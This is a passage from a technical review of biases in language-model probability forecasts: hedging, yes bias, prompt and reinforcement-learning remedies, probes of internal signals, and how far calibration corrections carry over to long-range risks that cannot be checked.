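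GPT-5.1 may still have hedged despite this result. Yuan and colleagues stretched forecasts from single runs, which have more random error than averages, and that error lowers the best-fitting slope. Alur and colleagues had stretched averages of ten runs. Stretching GPT-5.1's ten-run average would have been a closer comparison, but Yuan and colleagues' paper does not include it.

### What averaging leaves, bias by bias

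Averaging repeated runs of one model does not remove its yes bias. Averaging different models leaves the average of their biases, which helps little if most lean the same way. The 12 models of Schoenegger and colleagues still had a mean forecast of 57%, and averaging all 16 models that Cho and Koshiyama tested would leave forecasts for a question and its opposite summing to about 107%. Pairing models with opposite biases can do better, as GPT-5.4 at +10.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7 nearly cancel. With a single model, combining the forecasts for a question and its opposite cancels a constant bias.

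Hedging also remains after averaging, and because the average has less scatter, it may need to be moved further away from 50% than a single run. Alur and colleagues found that averaging more than a handful of runs brought diminishing returns. They also found that the median, or the mean without the highest and lowest forecasts, did about as well as the plain average, which suggests that random errors near 0% and 100% were not a major problem. When forecasts from different models draw on different evidence, there is a further reason to move their average away from 50%.

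An average of forecasts can't be more extreme than the most extreme forecast in it. If no run goes above 95%, the average of a thousand runs won't either, and adding one cautious answer of 80% to nine answers of 99% lowers the average to about 97%. Aitchison and colleagues' experiment provides no evidence about this bias, because they lowered every average above 95% to 95% and raised every average below 5% to 5%.

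Sensitivity to wording is partly random and partly systematic. When a model gives two paraphrases different forecasts by chance, averaging several runs of each brings the forecasts closer together. But if a stray remark in the prompt suggests 70%, it is present in every run, so averaging doesn't remove its effect. The same is true of a one-sided set of news articles, unless each run does its own search. Dividing the runs among several paraphrases and the opposite question would cancel some of these effects without requiring more runs. Yuan and colleagues had ten runs of both the questions and their opposites, but they report the effects of averaging and of enforcing coherence only separately.

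## Instructions and training as remedies

Averaging and statistical correction work on forecasts that a model has already made. Developers can also try to change how the model forecasts, by adding instructions to the prompt or by training the model on questions with known outcomes.

### Instructions against known biases

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 37 prompts with a control that only asked for a probability. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. The models could not search the news. The table gives results for the control and eight of the prompts. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

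| Instruction | Mean forecast | Mean distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 45.3% | 13.4 points | – |
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases it would happen | 42.7% | 15.2 | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical base rate | 42.8% | 15.9 | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | 43.5% | 17.2 | −0.011 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 45.8% | 13.7 | 0.000 |
| Ignore initial values and assumptions (anchoring) | 44.1% | 11.9 | +0.001 |
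| Don't favour round numbers | 47.9% | 14.1 | +0.011 |
| Update a prior with Bayes' rule | 47.6% | 19.9 | +0.030 |
| Propose five answers and select the best | 47.0% | 17.5 | +0.033 |

None of the three prompts aimed at a specific bias helped. After the warning about overconfidence, the forecasts were slightly further from 50%. The anchoring prompt moved them closer to 50% than any other prompt did, but left the score unchanged. The prompt about round numbers raised the mean forecast and probably worsened the score.

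In the main analysis, which allows for differences between questions and models, only the last two prompts in the table had significant effects after correction for multiple tests, and both were harmful. The published p-values seem to have been corrected twice. The frequency prompt's effect was 2.56 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.010 before correction and 0.128 after it, but the paper lists 0.128 as the uncorrected value and 0.774 as the corrected one. With a single correction, the last two prompts are still the only significant ones. However, the paper is wrong that no other prompt was significant before correction, because four helpful prompts and the harmful one about round numbers were. Chance alone would produce about two significant results among 37.

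The results were more favourable in a simpler analysis, where the frequency prompt, the base-rate prompt and a "step-back" prompt, which first asks for a general principle, all improved scores significantly after correction. But this analysis treats the four models' answers to a question as independent, although all four depend on the same outcome.

The prompts may have had little hedging to correct. If the control forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, their spread would have given a Brier score of about 0.214. Their actual score was about 0.22, judging by the averages over all prompts, so the models were roughly as confident as their knowledge warranted. The Bayesian prompt made the forecasts more extreme. With perfect calibration they would have scored 0.187, but they scored around 0.25, no better than always saying 50%.

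A second experiment added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tested 18 longer prompts, including prompts from other forecasting papers and combinations of the better short prompts. None improved the scores significantly. A prompt written by superforecasters, which asks for odds under several conditions, made the scores worse by 0.023.

### How an instruction can lower every forecast

The frequency prompt had the best score in the first experiment and the lowest mean forecast. Across all 37 prompts, the correlation between the mean forecast and the change in the Brier score was 0.66 (0.65 without the two clearly harmful prompts), so prompts that lowered the forecasts tended to improve the score.

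Lowering forecasts can improve a score without any better judgement about individual events. If a prompt lowers every forecast by d, then

change in Brier score = d² − 2d × (mean forecast − share of yes outcomes).

The formula depends on how many events happened, not on which ones. Suppose the mean forecast is 49% and 15% of the events happen. Lowering every forecast by 10 points improves the score by 0.058. If every question is reworded as its opposite, 85% resolve yes and a coherent forecaster's mean is 51%. The same reduction then worsens the score by 0.078.

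The numbers in this example come from Lu and Zhang's news experiment, in which Qwen2.5 7B gave a mean forecast of 49% after reading the news. They also tried a system prompt that stressed base rates and discounted speculative coverage, along with a stricter filter that kept at most five articles instead of ten. The mean forecast fell to 39%, and the Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.184. The lower mean accounts for 0.058 of the 0.066 improvement. The ranking score rose only from 0.722 to 0.744, and the filter may have contributed to that rise. Even the improved forecasts did worse than a constant forecast of 15%, which would have had a Brier score of 0.127.

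An instruction about base rates can still supply useful information. A forecaster who knows that most questions on a site resolve no should use that fact, as Phil Godzin's bot did. But the base rate depends on how people choose questions for that site, and it may not hold for questions from elsewhere.

The improvement in the prompt study probably didn't come only from lower forecasts overall. Lowering every control forecast by 2.6 points would have matched the frequency prompt's mean. If 35% of the study's questions resolved yes, that change would have improved the score by about 0.005, a third of the estimated effect. In the second experiment, a prompt combining base rates and frequencies lowered the mean to 38.4% but improved the score by only 0.004.

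Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. The mean estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. They describe this as removing about a third of the model's score of +10.0, but do not say which estimates the mean covers. The starting value of 49.5% is close to 49.4%, the probability of success implied by GPT-5.4's average answers for success (54.2%) and failure (55.5%) together.

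If that is what they averaged, the warning made GPT-5.4 less optimistic but may not have reduced its yes bias. A model that followed the warning would lower its forecasts of success and raise its forecasts of failure, and the two could still sum to 110%.

### Asking for several estimates at once

Another instruction is to give several estimates in one answer, with a weight for each. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) includes an example in which a model judged how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher both drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The model answered 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five, it gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

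Jhang tested the five-estimate format on judgement tasks about anchoring, hindsight, base rates, combined events and default options, not on forecasts that later resolved. Of 45 effects predicted in advance, 11 appeared. Only one exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b was told that an outcome had occurred and then asked for the probability of that outcome, its answers fell further short of 100% in the five-estimate format. The format may encourage this error, because an average of five estimates reaches 100% only if all five do.

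A later experiment tested the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points compared with asking for the estimates alone. Replacing the weighted average of the same answers with a plain average changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the harm came from asking for the weights. On problems with a calculable answer, asking the model to write out a short calculation almost eliminated the error.

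### Training on outcomes

Reinforcement learning can reward a model directly for accurate forecasts. The model reads a question that has already resolved, along with news from before the outcome, then writes its reasoning and a probability p. The training program gives it a reward of −(p − y)², the negative Brier score, where y is the outcome. It then adjusts the model to make higher-reward answers more likely.

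If the evidence warrants a probability of q, the average reward for stating p is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best policy is to state q. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. A model that hedges by forecasting 70% when its evidence warrants 80% loses an average of 0.01 per question, as does one that forecasts 90%. With enough varied questions, training should therefore remove both hedging and yes bias.

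The incentive not to hedge is weak near 0% and 100%, where hedging barely changes the Brier score. If most training questions resolve no and the model cannot tell which events are likely, the reward favours low forecasts in general, as the instructions about base rates do.

Just telling a model about the rule doesn't have the same effect. In one of their 37 prompts, Schoenegger and colleagues told the model that its forecasts would receive a Brier score. The score was 0.006 worse than with the control, a difference that could easily be chance.

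In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and later added 100,000 computer-generated ones. They showed the model the questions in chronological order, and only once each because repeated exposure taught it the outcomes. They tested it on 1,265 questions with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved.

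| Forecaster | Brier score | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 8.9 points |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 5.4 |
| Trained with ReMax, average of seven runs | 0.190 | 6.2 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 9.3 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 4.3 |

GRPO and ReMax are methods that use rewards to adjust the model. Averaging does not explain most of the gain from ReMax, since a version trained on only the 10,000 original questions had already reached 0.199 and 6.7 points. The calibration gap does not measure the direction of errors, so it cannot show whether training removed hedging, overconfidence or a yes bias.

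### Why standard settings produce extreme forecasts

Training with standard GRPO led Turtel and colleagues' model to produce extreme forecasts rather than hedged ones. It put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. For a question about whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press appearance, its reasoning described this as extremely unlikely, and its forecast was 0.000.

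The cause is a rescaling step in GRPO, which samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. This division removes the difference between a small loss and a large one.

Suppose the right forecast for an event is 90%, and the model samples two answers, 90% and 100%. Under the Brier reward, 100% does worse on average, because it scores 0.01 higher than 90% when the event happens but 0.19 lower when it doesn't. After the division, the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The 100% answer is better nine times out of ten, so it averages +0.8 and training makes it more common.

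Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive a general formula for this distortion. For a yes/no question with many sampled forecasts that lie close together, it simplifies to

training target = warranted log odds + currently stated log odds.

Training therefore pushes a model that correctly forecasts 80% towards 94%. The target rises with the forecast, so training drives the forecast towards 100% for any event that warrants more than 50%, and towards 0% for any event that warrants less. On questions with more than two possible answers, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities.

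In what they call modified GRPO, Turtel and colleagues removed the division, and the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% fell to 7.9%. Some answers then mixed Chinese and English or contained gibberish. With penalties for such text and the larger training set, the share of forecasts in those extreme ranges was 13.1%. ReMax avoids the problem caused by the division because it only subtracts an expected reward.

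### Training results from 2026

Ye and colleagues used the corrected method to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from Zhipu, to search for news and forecast the same event on several dates. The 230 test events came from *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of Polymarket questions with dated news. Because 190 of the events had more than two possible answers, the Brier score here adds the squared errors for all answers, so its values are not comparable with those for yes/no questions. Training improved the score from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771.

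Training could have improved the search, the forecasts made from the results, or both. To separate these effects, Ye and colleagues had the trained and untrained models each forecast from both sets of articles. With the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. Using the trained model's articles instead of the untrained model's improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model read them. Training therefore mostly improved how the model turned evidence into probabilities, a step where hedging and yes bias also arise.

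They also trained versions with and without GRPO's division. The division left the share of correct top answers about the same but made the probabilities too extreme, which mainly worsened the calibration term of Murphy's split. This happened with both Brier and logarithmic rewards, so a proper scoring rule is not enough for good calibration if a later step distorts the reward.

### Signals inside the model

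A model's internal state may contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the probability it writes down. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested this with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained for forecasting by reinforcement learning. The model answered open-ended questions, such as which court would hold a hearing, and gave its confidence in each answer.

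A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was trained to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. On test questions, the model's stated confidence differed from the observed accuracy by an average of 9.3 points, compared with 4.4 for the probe. The stated confidence was too high, not hedged. Answers with a stated confidence of 93% were correct 70% of the time, and those with 75% were correct 44% of the time. Below 50%, the stated confidence was close to the observed accuracy.

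The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on outcomes and the stated confidence had no similar correction. The two distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones about equally well, with the correct answer receiving the higher value in 75.6% of comparisons for the probe and 75.8% for the stated confidence. Statistically correcting the stated confidence might therefore have worked about as well as the probe. In a separate test on mathematics problems, a model trained for calibration had an average gap of 12.5 points after such a correction, compared with 14.3 for the probe.

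The evidence for hidden knowledge is stronger in GLM-4.5-Air, which had no forecasting training in this study. The average gap was 25.5 points for its stated confidence and 10.2 for the probe. The probe was also better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers, even after Sarfati and colleagues removed cases where the reasoning text revealed the model's stated probability.

To test how much the written reasoning matters, they made a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer at once by inserting an empty reasoning section. On 67% of test questions, this immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning. Reasoning barely changed average confidence and raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. On two sets of questions from another news source, the answers matched 64% and 56% of the time. Most forecasts were therefore settled before the reasoning began, though a large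 minority were not.

The reasoning also left out some of what influenced the forecast. Removing one news article from the 8B model's prompt changed the stated probability by more than 5 points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460 cases, the reasoning text changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt.

### Does RLHF cause hedging?

Alur and colleagues suspected RLHF as a cause of hedging, partly because the reasoning for a cautious forecast often mentions unexpected events. The probing results weaken that argument. If a forecast is mostly fixed before the reasoning begins, a sentence about caution may accompany the forecast without causing it. RLHF could still have changed the forecast that the model forms before reasoning, and so could the human text used in pretraining.

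Cho and Koshiyama's comparison of base and chat models shows that post-training can change probabilities considerably, but it cannot detect hedging. They cite earlier research that links RLHF to overconfident answers, the opposite of what Alur and colleagues hypothesize.

Other evidence counts against RLHF as a general cause of hedging. GPT-5.4 mini had been through post-training, yet its forecasts in InfoDelphi needed shrinking. Eternis-Forecaster is weaker evidence because its later training on forecasting could have replaced an earlier habit of caution with overconfidence. The GRPO experiments show how easily that could happen. Post-training can push forecasts in either direction, depending on the reward and how the training program processes it, so a developer's particular methods may matter more than whether it used RLHF.

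RLHF therefore remains a possible cause of hedging in some models, such as o3, but no direct evidence supports it. A direct test would compare a model's forecasts before and after RLHF, using the same resolved questions and news, and fit a slope and a shift to each set of forecasts. This test is feasible for many base models, since most of those in Cho and Koshiyama's comparison gave usable answers more than 90% of the time. Developers would also need to release versions from just before and just after RLHF, because the differences between base and chat models also reflect every other stage of post-training.

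## What the biases mean for questions that cannot be checked

Suppose a model gives a 3% chance that a pandemic will kill more than a billion people before 2100. People deciding on precautions now can't wait to see whether it happens, so any correction to the forecast has to come from questions that have already resolved, and published tests offer several.

| Correction | Where it worked | 3% becomes |
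|---|---|---|
| Slope 2.27 | o3 on ForecastBench | 0.04% |
| Slope √3 | o3 on ForecastBench | 0.24% |
| Slope 0.562, shift −0.508 | InfoDelphi on Polymarket | 7.9% |
| Slope 0.379, shift −0.408 | InfoDelphi on FutureX | 15% |

Applying the slope of √3 that Alur and colleagues fixed in advance gives the pandemic a probability of about one in 410. Applying the correction that Li, Tao and colleagues fitted to Polymarket questions gives about one in 13, which is some 32 times higher.

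Neither test provides much evidence about forecasts as low as 3%. Most of the improvement from √3 came from forecasts in the middle of the scale, and InfoDelphi's Polymarket score was best when it left forecasts below 30% unchanged. On FutureX, that version scored 0.2030, barely worse than the 0.2006 of the final rule, which turns 3% into 8.4%. The 7.9% figure therefore comes largely from extending a line fitted to higher forecasts.

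Researchers could narrow the gap by collecting resolvable questions to which the same model gives about 3%. If such events happened 7.9% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 37 independent questions would be below 5%. Ruling out 1% in the same way would take about 300 questions. But a correction fitted to 3% forecasts on these questions might not apply to the pandemic question.

### What a transfer assumes

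A correction fitted to checkable questions is right for uncheckable ones only if events with the same stated probability happen equally often in both groups. For Platt scaling, this means both kinds of question need the same slope and shift. There are several reasons to doubt that they do.

One is the base rate, the share of events that happen, which was 23.2% for the Polymarket questions. Suppose that only 1% of events like the pandemic happen, and that the model's forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't equally well in both sets. The odds should then fall by a factor of 30, which lowers the corrected forecast from 7.9% to 0.28%, close to the result from √3. But if the model's 3% forecast already reflected how rare such disasters are, this adjustment counts their rarity twice. Li, Tao and colleagues adapted their rule to new base rates using the outcomes of 30 questions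 from each new population, but uncheckable questions provide no such outcomes.

The effect of a correction also depends on the time horizon. A constant risk that reaches 3% over a century is about 0.30% per decade. Suppose the model gives both figures, so its forecasts are consistent. Correcting the century's risk with a slope of √3 gives 0.24%, but correcting each decade's risk and combining the results gives 0.04%. The Polymarket correction gives 7.9% when applied to the century and 20% when applied to each decade. The same correction can't be right for both horizons. InfoDelphi's horizon was also very short, since its documents could date from as late as the day before a question's deadline.

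Questions that cannot be checked also differ from those that can in the evidence available. A model can look up the latest poll before an election, but for a disaster in 2090 it finds mostly arguments and other people's estimates. Without search, the o3-based system was badly miscalibrated on open markets, while Claude Opus did fairly well on Polymarket questions with no news at all. When evidence is lacking, one model's forecasts may therefore need shrinking while another's need no correction. Alur and colleagues tested only unconditional questions of the form "will X happen by Y date?" and warn against extrapolating from one task to others that seem related.

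The way people write questions can also change the shift. According to Paleka and colleagues, most questions written from a news article would resolve yes because the article describes something that happened, so they had a language model change key details, such as the people or countries involved. Questions on prediction sites more often resolve no, and InfoDelphi's prompt included this fact. A model given that prompt may apply the sites' base rate to questions about the next century, where nobody knows whether it holds.

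Researchers have fitted corrections to one set of resolved questions and tested them on another. The last column compares the resulting improvement in the Brier score with the improvement from corrections fitted to the test questions.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| Halawi's questions | ForecastBench | 52% |
| FutureX | Polymarket | 27% |
| Polymarket | FutureX | 80% |

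The borrowed corrections still helped in all three cases, so this is only modest evidence that corrections are unreliable when transferred. But each pair of sets consisted of short-term yes/no questions, and the corrections were transferred between question sets, not between models. Yuan and colleagues found that applying √3 to single forecasts from GPT-5.1 made the Brier score 1.7% worse.

### What coherence can reveal

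Uncheckable questions can still provide some information about the biases. If a model answers a question and its exact opposite separately, the shift is half the sum of the two log odds, as shown earlier. The pair gives no information about the slope, but the model's forecasts for a partition can. A partition is a set of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen.

Suppose five outcomes are equally likely, so each should get 20%. A forecaster with a slope of 0.6 and no shift gives each about 30%, and the five forecasts sum to about 152%. A forecaster with a yes bias, with a shift of 0.55 and no hedging, would produce about the same total. Asking each forecaster about one outcome and its opposite distinguishes them, because the hedger's two answers sum to 100% and the other forecaster's sum to 118%.

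The outcomes need not be equally likely. If the warranted probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%, the same hedger states 62%, 30% and 21%, which sum to 114%. To estimate the slope, a researcher first uses complement pairs to find the shift c and then looks for the slope s at which the corrected forecasts sum to 100%:

sum of P((stated log odds − c)/s) = 1,

where P(x) is again the probability whose log odds are x. In both examples the answer is 0.6. For the pandemic question, the partition could consist of the decades in which such a pandemic might first occur, plus the possibility that it does not occur by 2100.

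This method works only if one slope and one shift describe all the answers in the partition. A slope estimated from outcomes near 20% may not hold at 3%, particularly if the model avoids very low numbers. Other errors can also look like hedging. In support theory, naming each outcome separately inflates the total even without hedging. Random error also inflates the total when forecasts are below 50%. For example, if five outcomes are equally likely and a model's log odds for each are 1.5 too low, correct or 1.5 too high equally often, its average forecast is 26% rather than 20%, and the five forecasts add up to 130% on average. Averaging the log odds of repeated runs before fitting the slope would remove this random error.

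GPT-5.1's forecasts give a reason to doubt that one slope and one shift are enough. In Yuan and colleagues' test, the typical gap between a partition's total and 100% was 35 points for prediction-market questions and 57 for questions about data series. For complement pairs, the gap was larger for prediction-market questions, at 28 points, than for data-series questions, at 13. These gaps are based on squared errors, which include random error and don't show whether a total was too high or too low, so they can't be used to calculate the slope and shift. But they suggest that the kind of error differed between the two groups of questions, even though the model and search tool were the same.

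A coherent forecaster can still be wrong. Suppose the warranted probabilities of three outcomes are 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model raises them to the power 0.6 and rescales them to sum to 100%. It states 56%, 26.5% and 17.5%. If it derives the probability of each opposite by subtraction, each pair also sums to 100%. The model is hedging, but checking these sums doesn't reveal it. Coherence tests also can't detect a forecaster who has misjudged the risk, since 3% and 97% are as coherent as 30% and 70%.

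Coherence may still help compare forecasters, as it did to some extent on resolved questions. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions that resolve by or in 2028, which will eventually allow a test over a longer horizon. They warn that a model trained to pass such checks could do so without forecasting better. Yuan and colleagues' reconciler learns from outcomes as well as coherence, so applying it to uncheckable questions again assumes that what it learned from resolved questions carries over.

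### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Karger and colleagues divide forecasters with good records into independent groups and reward each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. If people expect the other group to be careful and well informed, their best strategy is to work out the most accurate answer they can.

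Rewarding forecasters for agreement is a problem because any answer can win if everyone expects it. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they agree on how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. If Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious work, only 500 million remains stable, provided they expect careful research to lead everyone to that answer.

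Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on ten questions that did resolve, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to be scored against outcomes, against a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or not at all. The reciprocal group's forecasts were about as accurate as those of the group scored against outcomes (p = 0.40), and both groups did better than the unscored group.

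This measured the accuracy of each person's median estimate. A second measure also included their 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentile estimates, and the reciprocal group did slightly worse on it (p = 0.03). But that measure adds up the squared distances of all five estimates from the outcome, so people can improve their score by giving the same estimate five times. It therefore can't show whether reciprocal scoring leads people to give extreme outcomes the right probability, which matters most for rare risks.

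*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, notes that the experiment resembled scoring against a proxy more than reciprocal scoring. The superforecasters on the panel were competing to predict the real outcomes, which gave them a direct incentive to be accurate. On a question that cannot be checked, neither group can be scored against the outcome. In Karger and colleagues' second study, two teams of 12 predicted how various policies would change COVID-19 deaths. Nobody could observe those effects, so the study demonstrated the procedure but did not test its accuracy.

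Reciprocal scoring also can't correct a bias that everyone shares. If two groups of language models both forecast 3% when the evidence warrants 0.3%, each group predicts the other perfectly, and a model that correctly answered 0.3% would lose points for disagreeing. Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters may copy a bias they expect in others, and they rely on people with strong records being well calibrated. A language model's record comes from resolved questions, and its calibration on those may not transfer to questions that can't be checked.

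They also worry that a forecaster will ignore evidence that the other group lacks. Large teams help. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. Fifty copies of one model don't search independently, so they may all miss the same document.

Surrogate scoring scores forecasts against an imperfect stand-in for the outcome and corrects for how often the stand-in is wrong. *Replication Markets* (2020), a report on predicting which scientific findings will replicate, describes a version that estimates the stand-in and its error rates from all the participants' forecasts. If the error rates are right, the average score equals the Brier score against the true outcome.

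For rare events, small mistakes in those rates matter a great deal. Suppose the risk is 0.3%, and the stand-in misses 10% of real events and wrongly reports an event in 12% of the other cases. If the scorer assumes that both error rates are 10%, the forecast with the best expected score is 2.8%, about nine times the true risk.

### Proxy questions and early answers

Another approach is to trust the long-term forecasts of whoever does best on related short-term questions. However, *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) calls good proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive", and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament supports that view. The tournament collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The correlations between accuracy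 on those 38 questions and forecasters' estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was significant.

Short-term skill may still matter. With only 38 questions, luck affects each person's measured accuracy, which makes any real correlation look weaker. But the results gave little reason to prefer the people with high risk estimates over those with low ones, or the reverse.

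The direction of the errors also varied by topic. Forecasters expected too much progress in climate technology and gave too little probability to the AI progress that occurred. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. It did, though one such surprise doesn't show that 2.3% was too low. A slope of √3 would have lowered that forecast to 0.15%. The Brier score would have risen only from 0.955 to 0.997, but the odds against the event would have grown from 42:1 to more than 650:1.

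Proxy questions about rare events usually resolve no, which makes them poor tests. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none will happen, in which case a forecaster who always says 0% gets a perfect score. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

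Long-dated questions that resolve early have the opposite problem. Suppose 1,000 events each have a 10% chance of happening within a century, at a steady rate. About five will happen in the first five years, and their questions will resolve yes while the rest remain open. A forecaster who correctly gave 10% to every event will have a Brier score of 0.81 on the resolved questions and seem to have forecast far too low. To avoid this, a researcher has to ask in advance whether each event will happen within five years and score every question at that date. Even then, a model could be right about the first five years and wrong about the rest of the century.

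### How each bias distorts the forecast

If a model has one of these biases, its forecast for a rare risk can be affected very differently from a forecast near 50%. The table uses the slope and shift from the earlier worked example, and a model that never states a probability below 1%.

| Warranted | Hedging, slope 0.6 | Yes bias, shift 0.3 | Never below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 6.6% | 5% |
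| 1% | 6% | 1.3% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.13% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.013% | 1% |

Hedging exaggerates rare risks, by a larger factor the rarer they are, and so makes risks look more alike. Someone comparing a 1% risk with a 0.1% risk sees forecasts of 6% and 1.6%, so a tenfold difference shrinks to less than fourfold. The order stays the same, but someone dividing a budget in proportion to the forecasts would give the smaller risk too much.

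Hedging can make a policy's benefit look too large or too small, depending on whether the user measures the absolute or relative reduction in risk. Karger and colleagues estimate a policy's effect as the difference between a forecast that assumes the policy and one that does not. If a policy halves a risk from 1% to 0.5%, the hedger's forecasts fall from 6% to 4%. The estimated absolute reduction is then 2 percentage points, four times the true figure, but the estimated relative reduction is only a third instead of a half.

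Hedging can also make a risk look too small. Suppose a disaster requires five steps, each with a 90% chance once the previous ones have happened. The warranted probability of the disaster is 59%, and a model that hedges might answer 55% when asked about it directly. If the model is asked about each step instead and answers 79% every time, multiplying those answers gives only 31%. Breaking a question into parts can therefore make the distortion worse, even when each part seems easier to judge.

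Yes bias causes smaller errors. A shift of 0.3 in log-odds multiplies the odds by 1.35, which raises the forecast probability of a rare disaster by about a third. If the question instead asks whether the disaster will be avoided, the same bias makes the implied risk about a quarter too low. Some models are biased towards no, which reverses both effects.

A model that avoids extreme probabilities loses information that no later correction can restore. If it gives 1% whether the evidence warrants 0.5% or 0.001%, its answer only sets an upper limit. The errors also accumulate. Someone who asks about 50 independent disasters and gets 1% for each would calculate a 39% chance of at least one, even if every risk were negligible. Avoiding extremes also makes near-certain events look less certain than they are.

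Framing can push a forecast in either direction. Naming many ways a disaster could happen may raise the forecast, while naming many safeguards may lower it. News raised small models' forecasts whether or not the event later happened, and a search could easily do the same for long-term risks, since coverage of them largely discusses things that have not happened. Forecasters can eventually use outcomes to learn which wording or search method works better, but only on questions that resolve. When a question cannot be checked, the person who writes it may affect the answer as much as the model does, and the only way to detect this is to try several versions.

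### The case for reporting a range

Someone who has only the model's 3% and the two conflicting corrections has little reason to prefer either correction. Averaging the corrected values doesn't help, because the averaging method determines whether the result is above or below 3%. The ordinary average of 0.24% and 7.9% is 4.1%, while averaging their log odds gives 1.4%. Leaving the forecast at 3% and reporting both corrected values beside it at least lets the reader see how much depends on the choice of correction.

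An uncorrected forecast is also easier to reuse. If researchers later find the right slope for that model, they can apply it to the original 3%. If someone publishes only the corrected 0.24%, a reader who doesn't know about the correction may extremize the forecast again, lowering it to about 0.003%. Some forecasting systems already apply √3 internally, so whoever reports a forecast needs to say what correction the system has already made.

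The objection is that making no correction also assumes something, that the slope is 1 and the shift is 0. If the probabilities in partitions on closely related questions consistently sum to 150%, and repeated runs and different descriptions don't explain the excess, 3% is probably too high and the report should include that caveat. The range reflects only two tests, so it isn't a confidence interval, and the FutureX correction would extend it to 15%. It also doesn't account for the possibility that the model has misunderstood the risk altogether.

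A wide range can still settle some decisions. If a precaution is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds 20%, every corrected forecast in the first table leads to the same decision. If the threshold is 1%, the decision depends on which correction is used, so the forecaster needs evidence about the risk that the model's forecast can't supply. Before reporting the range, a forecaster can average over repeated runs, several wordings and the opposite question. These steps reduce random error, framing effects and yes bias, and they don't require data from resolved questions.
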